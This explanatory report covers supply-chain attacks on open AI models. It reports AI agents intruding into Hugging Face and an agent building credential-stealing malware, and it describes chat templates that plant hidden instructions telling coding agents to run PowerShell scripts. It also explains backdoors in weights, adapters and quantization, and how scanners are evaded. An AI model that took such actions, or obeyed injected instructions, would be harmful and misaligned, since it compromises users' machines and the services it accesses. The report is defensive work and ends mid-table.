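In July 2026, an automated agent system broke into Hugging Face. The company published a first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI later said that its own models were responsible and that it had been evaluating them for hacking ability.

Hugging Face's servers automatically process uploaded datasets, and the agents got in by uploading some that made a server do more than it should.

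The first way in used HDF5, a common format for scientific data. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in another file. The agents' files pointed to files on Hugging Face's server, which read them with its own permissions and returned the contents. These included the running program's settings, which contained passwords and access tokens. The server checked remote addresses against a list of permitted ones but did not check local paths, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

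*HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident*, by the HDF Group, which maintains the format, insists that this was not a flaw in HDF5 because the feature has been documented since version 1.0.0. That seems fair, but it also means that installing the latest version would not have prevented the attack. Anyone who processes HDF5 files from strangers has to block such references or run the program where it cannot read anything valuable.

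The second way in was a template injection. The agents put text into a dataset's configuration that the server executed as a template, which let them run their own code on production machines. The notice of 16 July also listed this method, but the other method it listed was a dataset loader that runs remote code, whereas the timeline lists the file reading.

Once inside, the agents collected credentials. One belonged to a shared account that had administrator rights over several groups of servers because of a configuration error. The agents also found the key that Hugging Face used to sign internal identity tokens, so they could make valid tokens instead of stealing them.

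Activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, until the company cut off access on 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which follows the later corrections to the timeline, lists what the agents reached:

- five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to hacking benchmarks;
- an internal database, which the agents read;
- service credentials and other secrets, including one object that held 136 keys;
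- a small number of source-code repositories, with permission to write.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models, datasets or hosted applications. It also found no unauthorised changes in its source code, and its published software packages matched their expected hashes. As the *Plain English* account points out, the agents had write permission, so they could have made changes. These findings are the company's own. Outside forensic specialists supported the work, but no independent investigation had been published by mid-August.

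Hugging Face's finding about software packages is stronger than its finding about hosted models, because it had a list of expected hashes to compare the packages with. For hosted models, it has said publicly only that it found no evidence of tampering, and a hub with more than three million public model repositories is hard to check by hand. Customers who had recorded hashes before 11 July could download the same files again and compare them without relying on Hugging Face's investigation, but those who first downloaded a model during the intrusion had nothing of their own to compare it with.

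The agents seem to have been looking for solutions to benchmark tasks, and nothing suggests that they wanted to alter models, so the case does not show what would have happened if they had tried. It shows that an attacker can get deep into a leading hub's systems by uploading files, which a hub has to let strangers do.

After the credential theft, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. With a model publisher's token, an attacker could upload an altered version of the model through the normal process, and it would appear under the correct account name. Pinning protects people who already have the genuine version, but new users need evidence of authenticity that does not depend on the hub.

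### What a signature adds

In a 2025 position paper, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn and colleagues argued that open models face much the same supply chain problem as software packages and need similar protection. They proposed that publishers sign their models and sign statements about how they produced them, such as what training data they used.

OpenSSF Model Signing is a format and a set of tools for doing this, from the Open Source Security Foundation. Publishers can use it with keys of their own or with Sigstore, a free public signing service. With Sigstore, it works as follows:

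1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in, for example with a company email account. Sigstore confirms the login and issues a certificate that ties a newly made signing key to that identity. The certificate expires after about ten minutes, so the publisher has no long-lived key to protect.
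3. The program signs the manifest. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can secretly edit.
4. The user's program computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. It then checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and whether the signer is the one the user expected.

The last check is the easiest to get wrong. Whoever uploaded the fake Qwen2 models could have signed them with an ordinary email account, and the signature would have been valid. A user who accepts any valid signature therefore learns almost nothing about where a model came from. The user has to know in advance which identity the real developer signs with, and has to learn it from somewhere other than the model's own page.

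Signing the whole folder also protects the chat template and the configuration, which signed software releases and dependency locks rarely cover, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*. If an attacker changes the template, the old signature no longer matches, but the attacker can still delete it and upload the model unsigned. A missing signature should therefore block installation if the developer normally signs its models, though it is not evidence of tampering if the developer never signs them.

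A developer can also search the public log for signatures that someone else made in its name. A thief who copies an ordinary long-lived key and signs with it in private may leave no such record.

A signature identifies a model's publisher but does not show whether the model is safe. A developer can sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned, and a dishonest developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor. Attackers have also issued malicious software releases with valid signatures. A signature on an old version stays valid even after someone discovers a serious flaw in that version.

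Safety tests are of little use unless the tested files are the ones installed. If a team tests a model in March and installs it on new servers in June, matching hashes show that the March results still apply. A signature also makes it easier to rely on other people's tests, because a user can confirm that an outside laboratory tested the developer's genuine release and that the local copy is the same. The user then mainly has to trust the developer, rather than everyone who could have changed the files on the way, including an intruder at the hub.

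### Recording a model's ancestry

Many models on a hub are modified versions of other models. People fine-tune a model for a new task, combine two models, or convert the weights to a lower-precision format to fit on cheaper hardware. Each change produces new files, so the original hashes and signature no longer match. Trusting the original developer doesn't give a user reason to trust whoever made the change.

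Uploaders on Hugging Face can use the base_model tag to name the model they started from. The tag is useful for tracing a family of models, but it is only the uploader's claim. An uploader may leave it out without meaning to deceive anyone, or may falsely name a respected model to look more credible.

A tag can also mislead by being accurate but incomplete. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker. These labels mean that someone has removed the model's safety training. The maker of one GLM-5.3 derivative states that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in tests. A record listing only "based on GLM-5.3" would be correct but omit this removal, the most important fact about the model. These uploaders disclose the change, but users cannot count on every uploader to do so.

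A good record of a model's ancestry includes the hashes of the original and new versions, who made the change, and how they made it, including any training data they used. The record can become part of the system's bill of materials, a machine-readable list of its components.

For a simple conversion, the team can download the original from its developer, verify it, and do the conversion itself. This is better than investigating the uploader because the team then knows exactly how the converted version was made. Fine-tuning is harder to repeat because it requires the same data and settings and may still not produce identical weights, so the team has to trust the person who did it or test the result.

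### How flagged models spread

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced what happens to models after a security scanner flags them. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that were listed, as of January 2026, in a database run by the security company Protect AI. The flags covered code that could run when a program opens the model file, hidden changes to the model's structure, and unsafe operations while the model is running. They then searched public code on GitHub for the models' names and searched Hugging Face for related models and applications.

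| Where the flagged models turned up | Number |
|---|---|
| Places in public code | More than 21,000 |
| Open-source repositories containing that code | More than 5,000 |
| Software packages | 185 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 419 |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | More than 1,200 |

Developers had used 3,757 of the models, or 22.1%, in at least one project in the public code the researchers searched. Use was concentrated. One sentiment classifier, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories, close to 9% of those affected. It was also the base for 24 fine-tuned versions and part of 82 hosted applications. Replacing a few popular models with safe versions might therefore remove much of the exposure.

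These figures measure exposure rather than harm. A flag can mean that a file uses an unsafe format or contains something suspicious, but it does not prove that the model has harmed anyone. Code that names a flagged model may no longer be in use, and some projects may have adopted a model before the scanner flagged it. A fine-tuned version may also use a safer format than its parent. However, the true numbers may be higher, because the search could not cover private company code and the count of fine-tuned versions relies on the voluntary base_model tag.

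The researchers also searched 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories for recurring patterns in how developers used the models. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. Developers often accepted the loading software's default settings or turned off its protections.

This suggests that few developers verify signatures, but the sample is not representative. It includes only projects that use flagged models, and the developers of those projects are probably less careful than most. A company could also verify a model in a separate step that does not appear in the code that loads it. Nvidia has signed the models in its own catalogue since 2025, but a signature protects only the users who check it.

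An organisation can repeat the basic search on its own code in an afternoon. It needs to list every model name its programs load, with the account, the pinned version and any flags on the hub. It should check names without a pinned version first, because the files they refer to can change before the next restart.

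## Opening model files without running hidden code

Even if a team knows who published a model, some model files can run a program when opened, with all the permissions of the software that opens them. Files that can't do this may still come with Python code or a chat template that does damage in another way.

### Why opening a file can run a program

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. It became a standard for models after PyTorch adopted it in 2018, as Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Art of Hide and Seek*. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which is called deserialization. A small interpreter inside Python runs the instructions in order. Most supply data, such as a number or text. Others import a function by name and call it with that data.

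The function calls are meant to rebuild parts of a model that are more complicated than numbers and text. For each part, the file names a function and gives its inputs. But the interpreter will call almost any function the file names, including one that runs a system command. The command runs before the loading program receives the model, so checking the result is too late to stop it. If the file also contains a working model, the user may notice nothing.

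Two newer formats avoid this problem. Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 for storing weights. GGUF followed in 2023 and is popular for running language models on ordinary computers because one file contains nearly everything the model needs.

| Format | What it can carry | What a program runs when it opens the file | Where the chat template is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Data, and instructions that call Python functions | Any function the file names, unless the loader restricts it | In a separate file |
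| Safetensors | Weights and a description of them | Nothing from the file | In a separate file |
| GGUF | Weights, settings, the tokenizer and the chat template | Nothing at loading, but the template runs before every answer | Inside the file |

This is how the formats should work. A bug in the loading program could still let a malformed file of any type run code.

Safetensors and GGUF also treat surplus data differently. The safetensors loader rejects a file unless its declared weights fill it exactly. Programs that read GGUF files read only the positions listed at the start of the file, so someone can add a complete Windows program to the end without changing how the model behaves. The added program cannot start by itself, but it ends up on the user's disk.

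Pickle remains common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025, and that more than a fifth offered no other format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. This suggests that new models use pickle less, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the earlier one includes old models that people still download.

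Large developers now usually release language models in the safetensors format, but versions fine-tuned by others often include pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file recording the training settings. The model runs without that file, so a team can leave it out of the download.

### Code and settings beside the weights

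Storing the weights as safetensors does not help if the repository also contains a program. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, needs new code for each new type of model. A developer can supply this code as Python files in the repository, and the auto_map entry in the configuration file specifies which files to use. The library runs them only if the user has set the trust_remote_code option to true, and it does so before reading any weights.

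ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack that used this route and two others, which the software security company JFrog found in November 2026. On 24 November, a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model. Its configuration pointed to Python files that stole credentials. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of the software that processes it.

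JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was part of ARTEX, a system for automated hacking, and ran on GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious code ran on the agent's machine and published the secrets it found there, including an OpenAI key and a database password. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It contained only code and no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. This version searched for stored models and database settings, which suggests that its target was a company that serves models to others.

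Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day. Only two were malicious models. Nine were tests of how software loads a tokenizer, and the other two were for stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The case is therefore weak evidence about how much harm such agents cause, but it shows how quickly an agent can replace a failed attempt.

Current default settings would have blocked all three routes. The transformers library leaves trust_remote_code off and processes templates in a restricted environment, and recent versions of PyTorch refuse this kind of pickle file. But a developer whose model fails to load may well copy a line from the model's page that turns on trust_remote_code. That setting lets any Python code in the repository run, so somebody should read all of it first and pin the version they read. It is often easier to choose a model that the library supports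 without extra code.

### Instructions in the chat template

Most chat templates are written in a language called Jinja. A malicious template can attack the machine by escaping from the template software, as the one in the fake Llama model was meant to do. The restricted environment in transformers prevents this, and C++ programs such as llama.cpp process templates without Python. A serving engine that uses Jinja without these restrictions is still exposed.

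An attacker can also use a template to add instructions to the conversation. Running the template in a restricted environment will not stop this, because templates are meant to add text. The user sees only their own message and the answer, while the model also reads the added instructions.

Pillar Security demonstrated the method in GGUF files in July 2025. Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, then tested it on 18 models and four serving engines. Some of their templates stayed inactive until a trigger phrase appeared, and some redirected an agent's tool calls. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that adds its instruction to the system prompt, which normally holds the application's own instructions. An attacker can change a template with a file editor, without the training that a backdoor in the weights requires.

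### The Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026, security researcher Düzgün of the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of these had GGUF files. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day.

An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of them on 22 and 24 November, advertising them as uncensored. Both files contained a Windows trojan (a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer) after the weights. Their chat templates were clean at first, but on 26 November Mir2k replaced both with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. If the user ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The trojan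 could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and webcam video, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

People who downloaded these models before 26 November have the trojan but not the command that starts it. The two models had 1,946 combined downloads by 27 November, and no published figure shows how many came after the change. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people were expecting, presumably to fill them later. These details come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

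The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, aimed at coding agents. If the latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

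Loading these files did not run anything, so a company that banned pickle and turned off trust_remote_code would have accepted all five models. The attacks depended on what a person or an agent did with the model's output, so an agent that can run commands needs its own restrictions even when the file format is safe.

Reports differ on when Hugging Face removed the models. Düzgün wrote on 27 November that all five were still online, and ThreatRoundup repeated this on 2 December. But Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had already disabled them, and KIberblick confirmed this on 29 November by querying the hub directly (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face must therefore have removed them on 27 or 28 November. By then the download count had reached 2,807.

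KIberblick also found a copy of one timdedid model on Ollama, another site for sharing models. The copy had been downloaded 173 times, and its hash matched that of the malicious file. Removing a model from one hub does not remove it from others, or from the computers of people who already have it.

As with the fake Qwen2 models, the download count does not reveal the number of victims.

### What five in 3.27 million shows

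Five in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 650,000, but most repositories had no GGUF file that could hide a trojan. Among repositories with a GGUF file, the rate was one in 45,000. Poisoned templates can also accompany other formats, and the scan examined 572,184 templates in all.

Earlier searches found far higher rates. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) mentions one that found 14 malicious models among 12,793, or about one in 900. Another, MalHug, found 91 among roughly 760,000, or one in 8,400. The searches covered different models and looked for different things, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean Hugging Face has become safer since then. The Malspark scan targeted poisoned templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so it would not have counted a malicious pickle or a Python script that steals keys.

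A scan also finds only what is online that day. Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories in the JFrog case two days before the scan. If a malicious repository stays online for one day, a yearly scan has a 1-in-365 chance of catching it. The timing was also lucky because Mir2k changed its templates on the day of the scan. A check of the templates a day earlier would have found nothing wrong, although the trojans were already in the files.

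The result shows that these two kinds of attack were rare among GGUF models on Hugging Face in late November 2026, at least in forms the scan could recognise. But people do not choose models at random, and all five models found to contain an attack used labels such as "uncensored" or "cyber" that attract a particular group of users. Someone looking for a new uncensored model that week faced a much higher risk than one in 45,000.

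### Restricting what a pickle can do

The simplest protection against malicious pickles is to refuse the format. If a model is available only as a pickle, a restricted loader can open it while permitting only the functions on an allow-list. PyTorch includes such a loader, the weights-only unpickler, and has used it by default since version 2.6.

A model that needs any other function will not load. Kellas and colleagues found at least one such model in 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories. Some libraries, such as the text-processing library flair, turn off the protection so that their own models work. One flair model has had more than a million downloads. People who use that model have to rely on Hugging Face's scanner, which marks some of the file's imports as suspicious although the model is harmless.

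PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate allow-list for each library:

1. It reads the library's source code, starting with the definition of the model the user wants to load.
2. It works out which types of object such a model can contain and which functions Python needs to rebuild them.
3. When the user opens a file, it allows only those types and functions.
4. If the file refers to something else, PickleBall substitutes an inactive placeholder and stops the program only if it tries to use it.

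The placeholders let a model load even if it contains unnecessary leftovers from training. Creating a list took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it slowed loading by about 2.6% on average.

The table compares PickleBall with other tools. The first four rows come from one experiment by Kellas and colleagues, and the last comes from a different set of files that Qin and colleagues used to test their scanner, DITTO.

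| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed | Harmless files blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | One allow-list for all models | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | An allow-list for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |
| ModelScan | Searches the file for forbidden functions | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for forbidden operations | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
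| DITTO | Simulates loading, and an LLM judges the risky steps | 0 of 92 | 0.7% of 959 |

The 37.7% block rate for PyTorch's loader overstates the problem for most language model services. All 95 blocked models came from four libraries: flair, one for audio and two for recognising objects in images. The loader opened all 157 models from the other 12 libraries, whereas PickleBall failed on two of them. A team that uses only text models may therefore gain little from PickleBall unless it needs flair.

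Finding no misses among 84 files doesn't rule out a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%, even if future attacks resemble those in the tests. Also, 82 of the 84 files came from collections that earlier scanners had already identified as malicious, so the test contained few attacks that were not already detectable. At least one of the files may not be malicious, since Qin and colleagues ran it in isolation and judged it harmless.

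Pradhan and colleagues report that one of their attacks got past PyTorch's weights-only loader, which no earlier attack had done as far as they know. The loader still stops ordinary malicious pickles, and leaving it on has no drawback. But a team should not rely on it alone when opening a stranger's file on a machine that holds valuable keys.

### What scanners miss

Scanners examine a file before anyone opens it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the hub lists the functions each pickle imports, so users can judge them. The hub also runs antivirus software and scanners from outside companies.

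Liu and colleagues searched five widely used machine learning libraries for ways to load a pickle and found 22. Existing scanners completely missed 19 of them. The researchers also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best of four scanners missed 89% of these. Pradhan and colleagues tested ten scanners, and their most successful attack evaded detection 63% of the time.

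Scanners generally miss malicious files because most of them check the names of a file's functions against a list of dangerous ones. Python has a huge number of functions, and new libraries keep adding more, so the list will always be incomplete. Scanners may also check the wrong place because they have to predict how a library will unpack a file. These miss rates come from researchers who set out to defeat the scanners, so they indicate what a determined attacker could achieve, not what share of everyday malware gets through.

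Some of these weaknesses persisted after Liu and colleagues reported their findings to the affected vendors in 2025. When Qin and colleagues later tried seven of the loading methods on three scanners, none of the scanners could scan the files. A team that accepts files when a scanner returns no result would have accepted all seven. Rejecting unscanned files would have prevented this.

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the hub scans every file after each change, and that a file without a result may be waiting for a scan or its scan may have failed. KIberblick reports that the hub scans only files under 2 GB, and a forum question about *ClamAV*, the antivirus program that Hugging Face uses, mentions the same limit. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight, so most useful language models would be too large for this scan unless their publisher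 split them into smaller files. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag the models from the Malspark scan.

False alarms are a problem too. Qin and colleagues collected 8,859 scan results for popular pickle files on Hugging Face. The hub labelled about a third of the files "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and the researchers found all 21 to be harmless. This may partly be because Hugging Face removes real malware quickly, so the flagged files that remain online are mainly false alarms.

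DITTO is designed to reduce false alarms by examining how a file uses a function. It lets the normal library find and unpack the pickle, then takes over and simulates the instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. Next it discards routine steps, which reduced 258 steps to two in one malicious model. An LLM then judges whether the remaining steps look like part of rebuilding a model or like an attack.

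In the tests, DITTO flagged 0.7% of harmless files. On a difficult set, mostly files for which Hugging Face had no scan result, PickleScan flagged 25.4% and another scanner, Fickling, flagged 99.6%, so blocking every file Fickling flags would in effect ban pickle.

Even a 0.7% false positive rate produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. Suppose one pickle in 900 is malicious, as in the earliest search above. Among 9,000 files, DITTO would correctly flag about ten and wrongly flag about 63, so roughly one alarm in seven would be real. A person can review those 73 files, but at its rate on the difficult set, PickleScan would raise nearly 2,300 false alarms, which is probably too many to review.

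DITTO's results come from its own developers. Its LLM reads material from a potentially hostile file, so an attacker might be able to include text that influences the verdict. Because DITTO covers only pickles, it would not have found the Malspark models or the second model in the JFrog case.

Düzgün published a free tool for GGUF files, gguf-radar, that looks for suspicious templates and extra data and can build a clean copy with the same weights. The published accounts give no miss or false-alarm rates. KIberblick notes that the tool was only days old, and advises reading its code and running it in isolation. The team should record the hashes of both the original file and the clean copy.

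### Loading a model in isolation

Isolation limits the damage when the other protections fail. The team opens the model in a virtual machine or a container with few permissions, with no network connection and no keys stored inside. If the file runs hidden code, that code can't steal keys or send data out.

Blocking only part of the network is much weaker. The models in the JFrog case sent stolen data to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository, using a key included in the code. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a malicious software package that stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. A firewall that allowed connections only to Hugging Face would not have stopped either attack. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. Downloading the files on one machine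 and opening them on another with no network connection is safer still.

Testing a file in isolation does not show that it is harmless. The trojan from the Malspark scan checks whether it is running on a virtual machine before continuing, and other malware may wait for a particular date or user. Isolation also does little against a poisoned template, which causes harm later, when the model is working with real users and tools.

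Isolation is particularly useful for converting pickles. The team opens the pickle in the isolated environment, saves the weights as safetensors, and takes out only the new file. Hidden code might alter the weights during the conversion, but this gives an attacker who uploaded the model little extra power, because they could already choose the weights. The new file cannot run code, but the team still needs to test how the model behaves.

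### Checking one downloaded repository

The order matters because the early checks only read the files, while later ones may run code from them. The team should do all of this on a machine without access to valuable data.

1. List every file and record its hash. Do not rely on file names to identify the format, because pickles can have many different extensions and can also be inside an archive.
2. If the repository has the weights as safetensors, delete any pickles. If it has only pickles, look for a safetensors version from the same developer before going any further.
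3. Look for Python files, and for auto_map in the configuration files. If the model works without them, leave trust_remote_code off and delete the Python files. Otherwise, have someone read all the code, and reject the model if nobody can.
4. Compare the chat template with the one from the original developer. Look closely at web addresses, commands, long passages of ordinary language and any rule that depends on particular words in a message. If the serving software allows it, supply a reviewed template separately so that it never uses the one in the model file.
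5. For a GGUF file, calculate where the last weights end and compare this position with the size of the file. Apart from a few bytes of padding, there should be nothing left over. The Mir2k trojan took up 11.5 MB, too little to notice in a file of several gigabytes without this calculation.
6. Run a scanner suited to the format. Reject a file that the scanner cannot read, and have someone investigate an alarm before deciding, since many alarms are false.
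7. Open the model in isolation, with PyTorch's weights-only loader on and trust_remote_code off. Convert any remaining pickle to safetensors. Watch for new processes and attempted network connections, which a model file has no reason to start.
8. Copy only the approved files to the internal store, and repeat the checks for every new version.

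## Testing downloaded weights for hidden behaviour

A model can pass every check for hidden code and still be malicious. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which malware scanners can look for, from tampering with its weights. Weights are only numbers, but an attacker can train a backdoor into them.

The attacker usually fine-tunes the model on pairs of examples. In each pair, one example contains a trigger and ends with the answer the attacker wants, while the other omits the trigger and ends with a normal answer, so the model learns to behave normally without the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that leaked data. A team testing such an agent in 2025 would have seen nothing wrong until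 2026.

A trigger can be something other than a phrase. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that responded to a style of writing or to any discussion of a particular person. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) concerns backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and cites one that activates when the user fine-tunes the model.

### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

Suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million. If a team tests 10,000 prompts, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is

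1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If a trigger phrase appears in one in a million prompts, a tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of encountering it, and an attacker can choose a much rarer phrase. Random text is no better, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 five-token sequences.

Even if the trigger phrase comes up during testing, someone has to notice that the answer is wrong. This is easy if the model writes an insult, but hard if it writes a program with a subtle security flaw.

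The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor in a very small Gemma model about half the time. Hughes and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and found that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor. But an attacker can train a model to ignore partial or similar triggers.

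### How backdoored weights reach a user

The simplest attack uses a tampered copy of a whole model. Hughes and colleagues made about 800 of these from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors were meant to make a model label harmful messages as safe. The most effective of these in Llama 3.3 70B worked on 96% of messages with the trigger and 8% of those without it. Backdoors meant to turn off refusals reached success rates of 82% on Llama 3.1 8B but only 22% on Qwen3-4B, so planting a backdoor does not always work.

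The backdoored models' average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of a clean version's, so a normal quality test would not have revealed the backdoors. Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answers, shifted by up to 10% in some models, but they rose with some backdoors and fell with others. A team would therefore need a clean version for comparison.

An adapter is a smaller download that can do similar damage. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often deploy them after only a quick check. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary backdoored adapters for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The adapters gave the attacker's answer on 94% to almost 100% of targeted inputs. One adapter,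 which chose tools for an agent, scored 96% on other inputs, compared with 99% for the harmless version.

People also merge adapters by doing arithmetic on their weights, without further training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that merged a useful adapter and a malicious one into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The useful adapter changed only the attention layers and the malicious one changed only the feed-forward layers, so they barely interfered with each other. After merging, the model's refusal rate fell from 98–99% to 9–10%, while accuracy on the useful task changed by about one percentage point or less. A team that tested only the useful adapter would have missed the drop in refusals.

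### Models that change when compressed

Quantization makes a model smaller by rounding its weights to a limited set of values. If these values are 0.1 apart, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. *AGENTQ* (2026), which extends the attack to agents, explains how an attacker can use this rounding to hide a backdoor:

1. The attacker trains a malicious model and works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value.
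2. The attacker then trains the model to behave well, but keeps every weight within its range.
3. The published model passes tests at full precision. When someone quantizes it, the rounding brings back the malicious version.

In the popular GGUF formats, the rounding of each weight depends partly on its neighbours, so an attacker cannot easily calculate the exact range within which a weight can change and still round to the same value. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that approximate ranges are enough for the attack. They estimated each range from the difference between a weight and its rounded value, and did not change some of the weights that determine the rounding.

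The original Llama 3.1 8B wrote code without detected security flaws 71.5% of the time. At full precision, the tampered versions did so almost 100% of the time, so they looked safer than the original. After quantization to the format the attacker had targeted, the rate fell to 13.5–20%. An attacker could also target nine formats with a single set of weights, which produced secure code in 11–44% of cases after quantization.

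Converting the weights oneself protects against a dishonest converter, but not against this attack, because even a correct conversion activates the backdoor. The original weights have to be trustworthy too.

Li and colleagues showed that an attacker can do something similar with only an adapter. The base model is genuine, but quantization changes its weights slightly, and the attacker trains the adapter to respond to those changes. The table shows how often the adapters gave the attacker's answer for the targeted inputs, with ranges covering five 4-bit quantization methods.

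| Task and base model | Harmless adapter, quantized | Malicious adapter, full precision | Malicious adapter, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation, Llama 3.1 8B | 7–10% | 7% | 48–94% |
| Financial sentiment, Mistral 7B | 0–4% | 1% | 94–100% |
| Choosing a tool, Qwen3-4B | 0% | 0% | 88–98% |

The attacker does not need to know the exact quantization settings, but the success rate fell as low as 25% with settings not used in training. With 8-bit quantization, the success rate was only 12–16%.

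These adapters do not need a rare trigger, because quantization hides the behaviour from anyone who tests at full precision. The moderation adapter, for example, approved requests about restricted subjects such as controlled drugs, and a reasonable test set would include some of these. Li and colleagues therefore propose running the same inputs before and after quantization. For each group of inputs, the team calculates

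newly wrong answers ÷ inputs in the group

An answer is newly wrong if it was acceptable at full precision but is unacceptable after quantization. The team rejects the combination if newly wrong answers in any group exceed a limit chosen in advance. The team checks each group separately because an overall score can hide failures in a small group. For example, if a group makes up 2% of the test set and 65% of its answers become wrong, overall accuracy falls by only 1.3 percentage points.

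Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization can also break the first kind of attack. In tests by Egashira and colleagues, this restored the security of generated code. However, Qwen2.5 3B needed about ten times as much noise as Llama 3.1 8B, and too much noise made the models worse. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes repairing the quantized model by using the full-precision one as a reference for good behaviour.

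### Training a model to keep generating

An attacker can also use a backdoor to attack a service's capacity or budget. The best-documented method comes from Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*. They first asked seven models for very long outputs, such as thousands of repetitions of a word, but the average length stayed below 2,000 tokens. They suspected that a model rarely writes an answer longer than the longest one in its fine-tuning data, so an attacker could raise the limit by adding one very long example.

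Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service for less than $1, using nine ordinary examples and one that repeated a word up to the model's limit of 16,384 tokens. Average output on 100 requests for repetition rose from 489 tokens to 16,384, so every answer reached the limit. GPT-4o mini gave the same result. Ratings of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions did not change.

This attack may be harder in practice than the word "one" suggests. The one poisoned example was 10% of the data, and the model went through the data five times. The experiment does not show what one poisoned example would do among 10,000. The model also produced excessively long output only when someone asked for repetition. A poisoned example with a long article or a long program did not work, even when the researchers repeated the exact request from training.

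An attacker who publishes a whole model can do more. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on data in which 1% of the examples contained a short trigger phrase. One method used answers that repeated a pattern and had no end marker. Another changed the training objective for the poisoned examples to

loss = λ × average log-probability of the end marker + ordinary loss

Reducing the loss during training makes the end marker less likely at every position, and λ sets the strength of this effect. With λ at 0.001, the attack failed on Llama 2 7B, but at 0.01 the model produced an average of 13,580 tokens. The table shows average output in tokens with λ set to 1 and the trigger phrase present.

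| Model | No poisoned data | Repetition examples | Changed objective |
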